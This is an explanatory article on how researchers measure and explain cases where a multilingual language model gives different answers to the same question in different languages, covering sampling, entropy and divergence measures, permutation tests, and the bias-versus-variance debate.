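# When one language model answers differently in different languages: what the disagreement says about uncertainty and values

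## What does it mean for a model to disagree with itself across languages?

A multilingual language model can answer questions in many languages. Cross-lingual disagreement occurs when the same question, asked in different languages, gets answers from the model that differ in meaning. It interests researchers because it might reveal answers that deserve less trust, either factual claims that are likely to be wrong or stances that have little basis.

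*Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance* (Piratla, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses the factual question "When was Kreeda Bharti established?" as its running example because the question derives from a Wikipedia article that exists only in Hindi. Kreeda Bharti is an Indian sports organisation established in 1992. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answers correctly in Hindi but often gets the year wrong in Hebrew. The correct year is the same in both languages, so anyone who saw two different years would know, without looking anything up, that at least one was wrong.

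Models can also disagree with themselves on questions of policy. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave nine models the official booklets for 48 Swiss referenda in German, French, Italian and Romansh, and asked for only a yes or no. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick voted yes on 65% of the proposals in German and 94% in Italian. Barmettler doesn't report the individual votes, but these rates imply that the model voted yes in Italian and no in German on at least about fourteen proposals. The task doesn't make such disagreement inevitable, since OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 47 of the 48 proposals.

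### An answer is one draw from many

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens. At each step it computes a score for every token that could come next, turns the scores into probabilities and picks one token. Picking at random in proportion to those probabilities is called sampling. When a model samples a whole reply this way, it has a distribution over possible answers rather than one stored answer, and a user normally sees a single draw from that distribution.

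Temperature is the setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. If z(i) is the score of candidate i and T is the temperature, the candidate's probability is exp(z(i)/T) divided by the sum of the same expression over all candidates. Suppose three candidate years have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 they become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at 2 they become about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As T approaches zero, the leading candidate's probability approaches 1, and the model gives essentially the same answer every time it gets the same question.

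The Kreeda Bharti question gives a small reason not to treat the zero-temperature answer as what the model "really" thinks and everything else as noise. At temperature zero, Piratla and colleagues got 1986 every time, which was wrong. At the default temperature the answers scattered, with a spread of 8.4 years, but their average was 1991.7, almost exactly right.

Temperature also determines what an experiment can detect. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) gave a political questionnaire to five models in English, Spanish and French, four times per language. They used a temperature of 0.5 because near-identical repeats carry no information about how much a model's answers vary, and counting them as separate observations would overstate the evidence. Barmettler ran every query at temperature zero. Llama's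 Italian shift is too lopsided to be chance, but when its answer on a single referendum changes from no to yes, this design cannot show whether firm opposition became firm support or the probability of a yes merely rose from 49% to 51%.

### Why scattered answers suggest doubt

Within-language variation is the spread of a model's answers to one wording in one language. It can be read as uncertainty because a model that has learned a fact should put most of its probability on one answer, so that repeated samples agree, while a model that hasn't should spread its probability over many guesses, so that samples conflict. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SAC3*, identify this as the assumption behind self-consistency checks, which sample a model several times and measure how far the answers agree. The crudest score is the share of samples that give the most common answer, so seven matching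 answers out of ten score 0.7.

Counting matches requires a decision about what counts as a match, since "1992" and "It began in 1992" are different strings with one meaning. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, dealt with this by introducing semantic entropy, a measure of uncertainty over meanings, which takes three steps to compute:

1. Sample several answers to the question.
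2. Group the answers that share a meaning. Two answers go together if each implies the other, given the question. A smaller language model makes that judgement.
3. Add up the probability in each group, and compute the entropy of the groups: minus the sum, over groups, of p times the logarithm of p.

Suppose four samples are "1992", "In 1992", "It began in 1992" and "1986", each with a weight of one quarter. If we count each string as a different answer, the entropy (with natural logarithms) is 1.39, the highest possible for four answers. If we group them by meaning, 1992 has three quarters of the weight and 1986 has one quarter, so the semantic entropy is 0.56. It would be 1.39 if the samples gave four different years, and zero if they all gave 1992. The original method weights answers by the model's own probabilities, which are unavailable for many commercial models, so researchers often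 use equal weights instead. Kuhn and colleagues found that semantic entropy predicted whether an answer was right better than the comparable measures they tried.

The argument is incomplete, though, because a model can be consistently wrong. When Zhang and colleagues asked a model "Is 3691 a prime number?" it said no each time and offered false divisors as proof. The number is prime, and three rewordings of the question all got the correct answer. Sampling the original wording more often would only have made the wrong answer look more reliable. They also found the opposite failure, where the first answer was correct and the later samples were not. Agreement is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an answer to be true, and finding out whether it is still useful requires counting how often it accompanies correct answers.

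*MLINGCONF* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines a system as well calibrated if, among the answers it gives with confidence q, a share q are right. If answers given with confidence 0.7 are right only half the time, the system is overconfident. Good calibration in one language does not guarantee it in another. On general-knowledge and reasoning questions, the typical gap between GPT-3.5's confidence and its accuracy was 23 percentage points in English and 41 in Thai. The model is old, and the confidence scores came from methods other than repeated sampling, but the result is a good reason to check calibration separately in each language.

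A system can use such a score to abstain, declining to answer when its confidence falls below a threshold that its operator has chosen. Raising the threshold means fewer answers, but a larger share of them will be right as long as right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones. The score doesn't have to be calibrated for this to work, but calibration lets the operator estimate how many errors will remain.

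### Translation as a test

Translation is a more drastic kind of rewording. The idea tested here is that if a translation preserves a question's meaning, a change in the answer cannot come from the meaning and so is evidence about the model. In *Found in Translation*, Gupta, Mehta and colleagues (2025) explicitly assume that every question has an equivalent version in each language. They measure cross-lingual consistency by translating a model's answers in other languages into English and comparing them with its English answer. In one example, Llama-3 8B explained Mendel's laws of inheritance in 365 words of English, covering three laws. Its Hindi answer, 85 words long in translation, left out much of this and contradicted part of the rest.

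Comparing a model's answers across languages requires no answer key, so it works on questions whose answers nobody has checked. But consistent answers can still be wrong, since a model may repeat one mistake in thirty languages. Asking again in the same language is an easier check, so using a second language is worthwhile only if it exposes errors that a second sample in the first language would miss.

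Researchers first studied consistency under rewording, which Elazar and colleagues defined in 2021 as a model giving the same response when the prompt changes but its meaning does not. On this view, a model that completes a fact in one phrasing and fails in another has learned something about the phrasing. Other groups had been comparing factual recall between languages since about 2020, and in 2023 Qi, Fernández and Bisazza made the cross-lingual consistency of factual knowledge a subject in its own right. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, extended the test to values, with some 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics. They compared answers across paraphrases and across English, Chinese, German and Japanese, reasoning that a person fluent in several languages would answer translations of a question similarly.

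### Facts and values

Using disagreement across languages to flag doubtful facts looks like the same procedure as using it to flag fragile values, but the two uses need different tests of whether the flag works.

Factual questions usually have a correct answer. A researcher can therefore collect a few thousand questions with known answers, find those the model answers differently in different languages, and compare its error rate on them with its error rate on the rest. If the rates are the same, disagreement across languages does not help identify errors.

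*Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) notes that there is no straightforward way to fact-check a normative claim. In its tests, GPT-4o-mini favoured Greece in the Aegean islands dispute when prompted in Greek, and Türkiye when prompted in Turkish. No answer key shows which answer was wrong, and it is not obvious that either was. Such a reversal can establish at most value instability, meaning that the expressed value (the preference visible in the answer, whatever lies behind it) changed because of something that should not matter. This label assumes that the language of the prompt should not affect the answer, which is open to question. Moore and colleagues assume that a model must be consistent to have a value at all, but they grant that consistency is not always desirable, for instance when a model has to stand in for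 a varied population.

Some questions fall between the two. "Who owns Crimea?" and "Is 'the Persian Gulf' the correct name for that body of water?" are both worded as factual questions. Alali and colleagues include them among their political issues, which is reasonable because anyone writing an answer key would have to take a side.

### What else could explain a disagreement

Chance alone produces a surprising amount of disagreement between languages. If a model answers yes with probability 0.7 in each of two languages, one answer drawn from each will disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), even though language makes no difference. With a spread of 8.4 years, as in the Kreeda Bharti runs, two answers in the same language would differ by nine or ten years on average, if the spread is roughly bell-shaped. The quantity of interest is between-language divergence, the difference that remains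 after accounting for variation within each language. Some such divergence does seem to exist, at least in mathematics. *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment with 32 sampled answers per problem and language, in which a small Qwen model agreed with itself more within a language than across languages.

The translation may also be wrong, in which case the model has answered two different questions. Piratla and colleagues examined a question about the first "Rock Basement" festival that repeatedly got wrong answers in Chinese. The Chinese version, translated back into English, asked about "Rock Cellar". Professional or official translations can also change a question's meaning. Levy Yeyati and colleagues audited the official Spanish version of their 62-item questionnaire and flagged ten items for such changes.

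A fact-checker hopes that uneven knowledge explains the disagreement. A model most likely learned a given fact in one language, the source language, and may recall it less reliably in the others, the target languages. Disagreement then points to a real weakness, but mainly in the target languages. Rejecting every answer on which languages differ would discard the correct Hindi answer about Kreeda Bharti along with the Hebrew one.

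Finally, the right answer may depend on the setting, and the language is a clue to the setting. Someone who asks in Japanese which number to dial for an ambulance probably needs 119, and someone who asks in French probably needs 15 or 112. A model that gives them different numbers is being helpful, even though its answers are inconsistent across languages. It is harder to say whether a model's political opinions should also vary by language. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (Weeber, Ceron and Padó, 2025) points out that public opinion differs between countries, and that a model would need separate opinions in each language to represent those differences. The study found very few differences in opinion between languages in the six models it analysed, across five Western European languages.

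## How is disagreement between languages measured?

To measure disagreement, a researcher translates a question, samples several answers in each language, converts the answers to a form that doesn't depend on language, and compares the results. Most of the mathematics concerns the comparison, but the earlier steps can themselves create disagreement.

*Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (Manev, 2026) used a pipeline of this kind for short factual questions, such as what the capital of Azerbaijan is. DeepL, a commercial translation system, produced the first translations, and a manual review of every entry removed errors. Each model was told to give exactly one answer and answered each question ten times at a temperature of 0.8 and ten times at 1.2. The wording varied at random among five templates, so phrasing accounts for some of the spread of answers within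 a language. GPT-5.1 then extracted the answer from each reply, right or wrong, and translated it into English. An answer's probability is its share of the ten replies, so Baku gets 0.7 if seven replies name it.

The conversion into English determines what counts as a disagreement. Manev instructed GPT-5.1 to leave the meaning of an answer unchanged, so "Catholicism" in Spanish and "Christianity" in Swedish presumably count as different answers, although they don't contradict each other. Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, compared answers directly by asking a language model whether each pair conveys the same core fact in the context of the question. Campese and Lauriola, in *Exploring Coherence of LLMs in Multilingual Question Answering*, averaged the similarity between the embeddings of pairs of answers. Embeddings are lists of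 numbers that place texts with similar meanings near each other. This method takes little compute, but similarity is a matter of degree, and "1986" and "1992" may well have similar embeddings.

Long answers are harder to compare because they can agree in part, as two explanations of Mendel's laws might. Gupta and colleagues had a model split each translated answer into claims and check every claim against the English answer. They then repeated the check in the other direction, so that both omissions and additions lower the score. To test this method, they translated English answers into ten languages and back, and compared the results with the originals. A perfect method would have scored close to 1, but the scores ranged from 0.86 for Japanese and Tamil to 0.94 for Russian and Spanish. A score of 0.86 for a model's Japanese answers would therefore be no evidence that they disagree with its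 English answers.

### Counting matches and comparing rankings

The simplest comparison is pairwise agreement, the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer in two languages, averaged over all pairs of languages. When answers are sampled, agreement on a question is the chance that one answer drawn from each language will match. Multiplying each possible answer's probabilities in the two languages and adding up the products gives this chance.

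Suppose a model answers yes 90% of the time in English and 50% of the time in Korean. The chance that an English answer matches a Korean one is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The chance is also 0.5 if the model answers yes 50% of the time in both languages, so a model whose answer depends on the language can get the same agreement score as one that answers at random in both. Some studies instead report how often the answers are the same in all languages. For example, GPT-5.4 voted the same way in every language on 47 of 48 Swiss referenda. This standard is stricter, because if one language out of four differs, the question counts as a failure even though half of the six pairs still agree.

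Pairwise agreement also compares only the top answers. Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, wanted a measure that used the whole ranking and counted shared mistakes as consistency. An earlier measure divided the number of questions a model got right in both languages by the number it got right in at least one, so naming the same wrong employer in English and Spanish did not count as consistency.

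Their measure, RankC, starts from a fixed list of candidate answers translated into every language. For "Steve Jobs worked for", the list has ten entries, including Apple, Microsoft and (less plausibly) Alexandria. The model's probabilities rank the candidates separately in each language. For each depth j, P@j is the share of the top j candidates that the two rankings have in common. RankC is a weighted average of these shares:

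RankC = w(1) × P@1 + w(2) × P@2 + … + w(N) × P@N

Here N is the number of candidates, and w(j) is proportional to e^(N−j), scaled so the weights add up to 1. Each depth has about 37% of the weight of the one before it, and with ten candidates the top position has 63% of the total. The score for a pair of languages is the average over questions.

Suppose the model ranks Apple first and Microsoft second in English, reverses them in Hungarian, and orders the other eight candidates identically. P@1 is 0 and every other share is 1, so RankC is 0.37, even though the model would give different answers in the two languages. Two unrelated rankings of ten candidates would average about 0.16. BLOOM-3b, which Qi and colleagues tested with about ten candidates per question, averaged 0.25 across 17 languages, not far above the score for unrelated rankings. Larger BLOOM models answered slightly more factual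 questions correctly but were only about two percentage points more consistent. All these models are very small by current standards.

Researchers still use RankC, for instance in *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (2026). *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) uses a similar measure, Spearman's rank correlation between a model's orderings of the same multiple-choice options in two languages. Such measures test how a model chooses among given options, and its choice may differ from the answer it would write unaided. RankC also needs the model's probabilities, which many commercial providers don't disclose.

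### Separating doubt from the effect of language

Jensen–Shannon divergence needs neither a candidate list nor access to probabilities. It measures how far apart two or more distributions are, and researchers can estimate it from sampled answers alone. For L languages with answer distributions p(1) to p(L):

divergence = H(average of the distributions) − average of H(p(1)), …, H(p(L))

H is entropy, as in semantic entropy, but with logarithms to base 2, so it is measured in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. For two languages, the divergence ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no answers in common. It can also be read as how much, on average, we learn from a single answer about the language it came from.

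Moving one term to the other side gives a decomposition:

entropy of the pooled answers = average entropy within languages + divergence between languages

This separates within-language variation from between-language divergence, which pairwise agreement runs together. With two possible answers and three languages, it works out as follows.

| Share of yes answers in the three languages | Pooled entropy (bits) | Average within languages | Between languages |
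|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 50%, 10% | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 50%, 50%, 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 90%, 90%, 90% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 100%, 100%, 0% | 0.92 | 0 | 0.92 |

In the 90/50/10 case, the entropies within the three languages are 0.47, 1 and 0.47 bits, which average 0.65 bits. The pooled answers split evenly between yes and no, so their entropy is 1 bit. The divergence is the pooled entropy minus the average, or 0.35 bits.

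The pooled answers are the same for the 90/50/10 model and for one that sits at 50% in every language, but the two cases call for different responses. A model at 50% in every language probably doesn't know the answer or has no settled leaning, and asking it in another language is no more informative than asking again in the same one. At 90/50/10, about a third of the uncertainty comes from differences between languages. On a factual question, the model may recall the fact better in one language than another, or a translation may be faulty. On a question of values, the pattern may indicate value instability. The divergence is the same in all these cases, so telling them apart requires other evidence.

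When languages disagree in an experiment at temperature zero, the result is almost always a pattern like 100/100/0, which looks like the clearest case of a language effect. But the entropy within each language is zero by construction at that temperature, so the decomposition attributes all of the disagreement to language, even if the underlying probabilities are close.

### Ten samples exaggerate the divergence

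The table uses true probabilities, but a researcher has only samples. Suppose a model's true probability of answering yes is 50% in both English and Korean, and a researcher draws ten answers in each language. The numbers of yes answers will match only 18% of the time. When they differ, the estimated divergence is above zero. It can never be below zero, so these overestimates don't cancel out. The estimate therefore averages about 0.04 bits, even though the true divergence is zero.

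According to Stewart's *Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2019), this bias is on the order of 1/N, where N is the number of samples, so doubling the samples roughly halves it. The bias also depends on the number of possible answers, according to *Permutation Jensen-Shannon distance* (2022), a study of time series. With four equally likely answers instead of two, ten samples per language would give an average divergence of about 0.13 bits by chance.

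A permutation test shows whether an observed divergence is larger than chance would produce. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) uses one to compare a model's answers to two prompts, and two translations of a question are simply two prompts. The test has four steps:

1. Compute the divergence between the languages' answers.
2. Put all the answers in one pile and deal them out again at random, giving each language as many as it had before.
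3. Recompute the divergence, and repeat the shuffle many times, perhaps 10,000.
4. Count the shuffles that gave a divergence at least as large as the real one. Add one to that count and to the number of shuffles, and divide. The result is the p-value.

If language makes no difference, the observed divergence should be similar to the divergence typically found after shuffling the language labels. With more than two languages, the test statistic can be the average divergence over all pairs. *Evaluating Language Models as Spatial Priors for Object-Goal Navigation* (2026) uses this statistic to compare types of room.

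Ten samples per language are often too few to distinguish a real disagreement from chance. Suppose a model answers yes seven times out of ten in English and three times out of ten in Korean. This apparent reversal gives an estimated divergence of 0.12 bits, but randomly shuffling the answers between the two languages would produce a divergence at least that large 18% of the time. Eight against two would be stronger evidence, with a p-value of about 0.02. Even then, a researcher who tests 1,000 questions at the 2% level should expect up to 20 false positives.

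To test for disagreement across a whole benchmark, a researcher can shuffle answers among languages within each question and combine the results, which gives much more statistical power. *PowerBench* (2026), a test of how models handle requests that would shift power, does this with one verdict per prompt in each of eight languages. It measures the gap in refusal rates between a model's most refused and least refused languages, then randomly reassigns each prompt's eight verdicts among the languages to find the gap expected by chance. The shuffle keeps the number of refusals for each prompt the same and removes only the link with language. This method can detect that a model refuses more in one language overall, but it would miss a model that refuses the same number of requests in every language while differing in which ones it refuses.

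Even when a permutation test finds a significant difference between two answer distributions, a mistranslated question may have caused it. Such a difference is real, so more samples will only make it more significant.

### Accurate models agree with themselves more

A question with one right answer can have many wrong ones, so consistency on factual questions tends to rise with accuracy even if nothing else about the model changes. If a model gets 60% of questions right in each of two languages, independently, and its wrong answers never coincide, its answers match on 36% of questions. If accuracy rises to 80%, they match on 64%. RankC has the same problem, since a model that ranks the right answer first in both languages gets at least 63% of the available score on a ten-candidate question.

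Campese and Lauriola found that, across eleven models, more accurate models tended to give more similar answers, as expected, but the association was loose. The correlation was 0.39 over six languages and 0.64 in English alone. Qwen3 235B was the most accurate model, at 41%, but Apertus 70B gave more similar answers and was only 32% accurate.

Diskind and colleagues tested a method in which the model works through a question in many languages and combines the results, instead of answering directly in the language of the question. The method made models more accurate, and consistency between pairs of languages rose from 49.8% to 74.1%. To find out how much of the increase came from higher accuracy, they grouped every pair of answers by whether both, one or neither was right. They measured how often answers agreed in each group under direct answering, then calculated what overall consistency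 would be if those rates stayed fixed and only the sizes of the groups changed.

Suppose, hypothetically, that under direct answering two answers agree 98% of the time when both are right, 10% when only one is right and 30% when both are wrong. If the new method puts 60% of pairs in the "both right" group and 20% in each of the others, expected consistency is 0.6 × 98% + 0.2 × 10% + 0.2 × 30%, or about 67%. Accuracy would not explain any consistency above that level.

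In the actual experiment, expected consistency was 68.1%, so accuracy accounts for about three quarters of the rise and leaves 6.0 percentage points unexplained. When the model reasoned only in the question's own language before answering, the unexplained gain was 1.7 points. Diskind and colleagues checked these results with a logistic regression and a Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test, which compares two methods within each group and combines the evidence across groups. In the regression, with group held constant, the odds of agreement were about 2.4 times as high under the multilingual method as under direct answering. The p-values were below 0.001, but they may overstate the certainty because both tests in their standard form treat the pairs as independent, and the same answer appears in as many as twelve pairs.

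The extra 6 points of consistency, beyond the gain in accuracy, may come from the model making the same mistake in more languages, which would make errors harder to catch. If a question has one right answer and the judge makes no mistakes, two right answers always agree and a right answer never agrees with a wrong one, so consistency has room to change only in pairs where both answers are wrong. Diskind and colleagues reasonably value consistency because it makes a system predictable, but comparing languages can't reveal a mistake that the model repeats in all of them. Real questions and judges don't always meet these conditions, and the published results don't break the gain down by group, so it's unclear how much of it is shared error.

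Questions about values have no accuracy to control for, but a model can still agree with itself across languages because it favours one response whatever the question. A model that answers yes to 90% of proposals in each of two languages, regardless of their content, will give the same answer in both 82% of the time.

### How large is the disagreement?

Manev measured disagreement in Gemma 3 12B, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen 3 30B-A3B and Llama 4 Maverick, four models with downloadable weights released in 2025. The questions covered seven kinds of fact in English, German, Spanish, Swedish, Bulgarian and Korean. The average distance between two languages ranged from 0.13 for Spanish and Swedish to 0.28 for Bulgarian and Korean. When grouped by kind of fact, the average distance was 0.13 for capitals, 0.36 for religion, 0.40 for city of origin and 0.41 for occupation.

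These figures are Jensen–Shannon distances, which are the square roots of the divergences. Distances of 0.13, 0.28 and 0.41 correspond to divergences of about 0.02, 0.08 and 0.16 bits. These conversions assume base 2 logarithms, since Manev doesn't state the base. Natural logarithms are ruled out because they limit the distance to 0.83, and one average in the results is 0.853. With two possible answers, the distance between a language that splits 66/34 and one that splits 34/66 is 0.28. An average of 0.28 could also come from a model that gives completely different answers on 28% of questions and identical answers on the rest.

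Some of this distance is due to chance. If a model split its answers 50/50 in both languages, ten samples from each would still show an average distance of about 0.15. Manev attributes the differences to language rather than sampling noise because the pattern was the same at both temperatures, but sampling noise would increase the distance at both temperatures too. Manev doesn't report a simple control comparing two batches of ten answers in the same language. Noise also adds more distance when more answers are plausible, so it probably inflates the results for occupations more than for capitals. It is unlikely to explain the whole distance of 0.41, which chance alone would produce only if the model were guessing among about five equally likely answers on a typical question.

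The averages are also a poor guide to everyday questions, because Manev deliberately chose kinds of fact that can have several correct answers and included disputed cases. The chess champion Boris Spassky held more than one citizenship during his life, so a model that answers "France" in Spanish and "Russia" in Bulgarian could be right both times. The averages also include gpt-oss-20b, which Manev found to be severely degraded outside English. The figure for capitals is the smallest but the most useful for finding errors, because a country nearly always has only one capital.

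## Why does one model give different answers in different languages?

When a model gives the right answer in Hindi and a wrong one in Hebrew, there are two main explanations. On the bias account, knowledge stays tied to the language in which the model learned it, so the Hebrew answer comes from a different distribution, with a different most likely answer. On the variance account, the most likely answer is the same in both languages but has a lower probability in Hebrew, so a single Hebrew sample is more likely to miss it. The size of the disagreement doesn't show which explanation is correct.

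Repeating the question can help distinguish variance from bias. If variance is the cause, the model's answers in Hebrew will vary, but the right one will be the most common. If bias is the cause, the model may give the same wrong answer every time, and only asking in another language would expose the error.

### Can a model learn the same thing twice?

A model could in principle learn each fact once and use it in every language, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee this. Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, trained small models on up to eight artificial copies of English. The copies differed only in the token numbers that encoded the text, so anything a model learned from one copy applied to the others, but the models mostly failed to reuse it. In one comparison, a model with 42 million parameters needed five times as many training steps with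 eight copies as with one to reach the same prediction error. Adding translations between the copies rarely helped, even though the models soon translated almost perfectly. When all the copies began training with identical values, the slowdown disappeared, so a shared solution existed but ordinary training had not found it.

Real languages give a model more help, such as shared names and numerals, and the largest models in these experiments had only about a billion parameters. The experiments make separate storage plausible, but they don't show how common it is in frontier models. According to *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026), it is still largely unknown whether models store facts in shared or language-specific parameters.

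### Facts documented in one language

In *ECLeKTic*, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) tested models on facts that probably appeared mainly in one language in the training data. For each of 12 languages, they selected Wikipedia articles with no counterpart in the other 11. Gemini wrote a question from each article, and human annotators checked the questions and translations. One question is who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German. The answer, Tobias Meister, had an article only in the German Wikipedia. The benchmark has 384 questions, each in all 12 languages.

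Its transfer score is the share of questions a model answers correctly in the source language that it also answers correctly in a target language. Gemini 2.0 Pro, one of the best models at the time, scored 65%. Its scores for individual language pairs ranged from 23.5% for Portuguese facts asked about in Japanese to 100% for German facts asked about in Indonesian. Transfer was generally easier between languages with the same script.

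A low transfer score can result from chance as well as bias. If a model had no language barrier and answered each question correctly 65% of the time in every language, including the source language, its expected transfer score from single answers would also be 65%.

The same problem affects comparisons of where a model succeeds. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) looked at questions about regional knowledge that a model answered correctly in either English or the original language, but not both. On these questions, frontier models were right in the original language 61% to 73% of the time. Some knowledge may be available only in the original language, but independent errors could also produce this split. A model that is right 80% of the time in the original language and 65% of the time in English, with independent errors on each attempt, would succeed only in the original language on 28% of attempts and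 only in English on 13%. The original language would then account for 68% of the one-sided successes.

Hints provide better evidence about whether the knowledge is missing. When Goldman and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash which language a fact came from, its transfer score rose from 62.3% to 70.0%. Adding the source article's title raised it to 75.8%. The name of a language reveals very little about the answer, so the model must already have had some of the facts it failed to produce. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), which wasn't specifically about languages, similarly found that more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors were failures to recall facts the model had encoded.

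### A model of bias and variance

Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint*, a version of the paper with the Kreeda Bharti example, turned the two accounts into a mathematical model. Every possible answer has a score, and a higher score means a higher probability. The scores have a direction (which answers score higher than others) and a scale (how far apart they are). In the simplified form used in the proofs, the probability of answer k is proportional to:

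exp(α(s) × z(k)) in the source language

exp(α(t) × z(k)) in the target language

Here z(k) is the score of answer k, and α(s) and α(t) scale the scores in the source and target languages. On the variance account, both languages have the same z, but α(t) is smaller. The ratio γ = α(t)/α(s) measures how firm the model's answers are in the target language relative to the source language. Halving the scale has the same effect as doubling the temperature, bringing the probabilities closer together without changing their ranking. On the bias account, the vector of scores points in a different direction in the target language, so a different answer ranks first.

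Variance and bias may both contribute, so the full model treats target-language answers as a mixture of a variance component and a bias component. The mixing share π is the average weight of the variance component, so it would be 1 if variance alone explained the answers and 0 if bias alone did.

A researcher can reduce the randomness in the answers, for instance by taking a majority vote. The languages should then agree less often if bias separates them (Proposition 1) and more often if only variance does (Proposition 2).

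Suppose a model always answers either 1992 or 1986, and in Hindi it answers 1992 70% of the time. If it answers 1992 in Hebrew 60% of the time, single answers in the two languages match 54% of the time, and majority votes over eleven answers in each language match 71% of the time. If it answers 1992 in Hebrew 40% of the time, single answers match 46% of the time and majority votes match 29% of the time.

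Proposition 3 concerns confidence, defined as the probability of the most likely answer. If the variance account is right, there are m possible answers and confidence in the source language is c, then:

target confidence ≥ 1 / (1 + (m − 1)^(1−γ) × ((1 − c)/c)^γ)

With ten possible answers, γ = 0.5 and c = 0.90, the first term in the product is √9 = 3 and the second is √(1/9) = 1/3. Their product is 1, so target confidence is at least 1/2. The table gives the minimum for other cases, all with γ = 0.5.

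| Confidence in the source language | Minimum in the target language, 10 possible answers | Minimum in the target language, 100 possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| 0.999 | 0.91 | 0.76 |

These are worst cases, in which all the other answers are equally likely. If one other answer had all of the remaining 10% in the source language, a confidence of 0.90 would fall to 0.75. The bound explains why slight doubt in one language can become serious doubt in another, and why very firm knowledge should survive. It isn't a practical guarantee, because γ is unknown and the bound fails if there is bias.

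### Averaging brings the languages together

Piratla and colleagues tested the model on ECLeKTic and on a mixed-language version of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Chua and colleagues created the mixed-language version in 2024 by translating answer options into randomly chosen languages. Piratla's team ran the tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-R1, sampling ten answers per question at the default temperature.

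On both benchmarks, answers in the source and target languages moved closer together as the researchers averaged more of them. They estimated π at about 0.9 on ECLeKTic and 0.95 on mixed-language MMLU, and concluded that variance causes most of the gap. Agreement also rose with the model's confidence in its source-language answers, and the gap nearly disappeared when that confidence was high, as Proposition 3 predicts. But this pattern may also arise because the model is most confident about facts that appeared in several languages in its training data, even though the benchmark was designed to exclude such facts.

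The most convincing result comes from the ECLeKTic questions that ask for a year, because a program can compare years without judging meaning. Accuracy in the target languages rose as the researchers combined more answers. With ten answers, it no longer differed significantly from source-language accuracy for three of four models. However, these questions make up only about 18% of ECLeKTic, or fewer than a hundred distinct questions, so the comparison could easily have missed a real gap of several points.

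The researchers also tried putting five translations of a question into the prompt beside the original. They excluded translations in the source language's script, so that the model wouldn't see the original spelling of a name. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy in target languages rose from 49.0% to 54.5%, while its accuracy in source languages fell slightly, from 59.9% to 57.6%. Piratla and colleagues interpret this as a reduction in variance, but an extra language might also give the model a new way to reach a fact. Nor did the method always help. On facts from Hebrew or Indonesian, tested in those two languages, GPT-5's transfer score fell from 46.6% to 31.0%. (This score, unlike Goldman and colleagues', is a share of all questions.)

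### Why the estimate of π may be too high

For ECLeKTic, π is the share of questions on which the distance between the average source answer and the average target answer was smaller with ten answers than with one. The answers are embeddings, so the averages are averages of lists of numbers. But averaging removes noise whether or not the languages favour the same answer. If N is the number of answers in each language, the expected squared distance is:

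(true difference between the languages)² + noise/N

Suppose a model always answers 1992 in Hindi, while its Hebrew answers have a mean of 1986 and a standard deviation of eight years. The root-mean-square distance between the two languages is 10 years for single answers and about 6.5 years if we average ten answers in each language. Averaging reduces the distance even though the Hebrew answers are biased, but it can never bring it below six years. Embeddings have hundreds of numbers, most of them probably unrelated to any particular bias, so averaging should reduce the distance on nearly every question where answers vary. A π of 0.9 is therefore weak evidence for the variance account. The distance that remains after averaging would be more informative than the share of questions on which it falls.

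Proposition 1 also needs a stronger assumption than that the two languages favour different answers, because a moderate reduction in temperature can still make their answers agree more often. Suppose the two leading answers have probabilities of 40% and 35% in English, and 25 other answers have 1% each. In Korean, the two leading answers swap places. If we sample one answer in each language, the two match 28% of the time. If we halve the temperature in both languages, they match 48% of the time, because the unlikely answers have almost disappeared. Agreement eventually falls towards zero, but only as the temperature falls further.

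For mixed-language MMLU, the researchers estimated π as one minus the average mismatch. The mismatch is zero if the model favours the same answer in both versions of a question. Otherwise, it is the difference between the probabilities the model gives in the two versions to the answer it favoured in the original. If the model favours A by 60 to 40 in the original and B by 60 to 40 in the mixed version, the mismatch is only 0.2. The average also includes the questions on which the two answers agreed, so if they agreed on 95% of questions, π would be at least 0.95 even if bias caused every disagreement.

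The estimate for ECLeKTic is likewise a share of all the questions rather than of the gap, and the gap is small. GPT-5 was 6 percentage points more accurate in the source language than in the target languages, and the other models were between 4 and 13 points more accurate. If one question in ten were biased, that alone could explain most or all of many of these gaps. But when Piratla and colleagues checked a few questions that still looked biased after averaging, they found faulty translations, which make π too low as a measure of the model itself.

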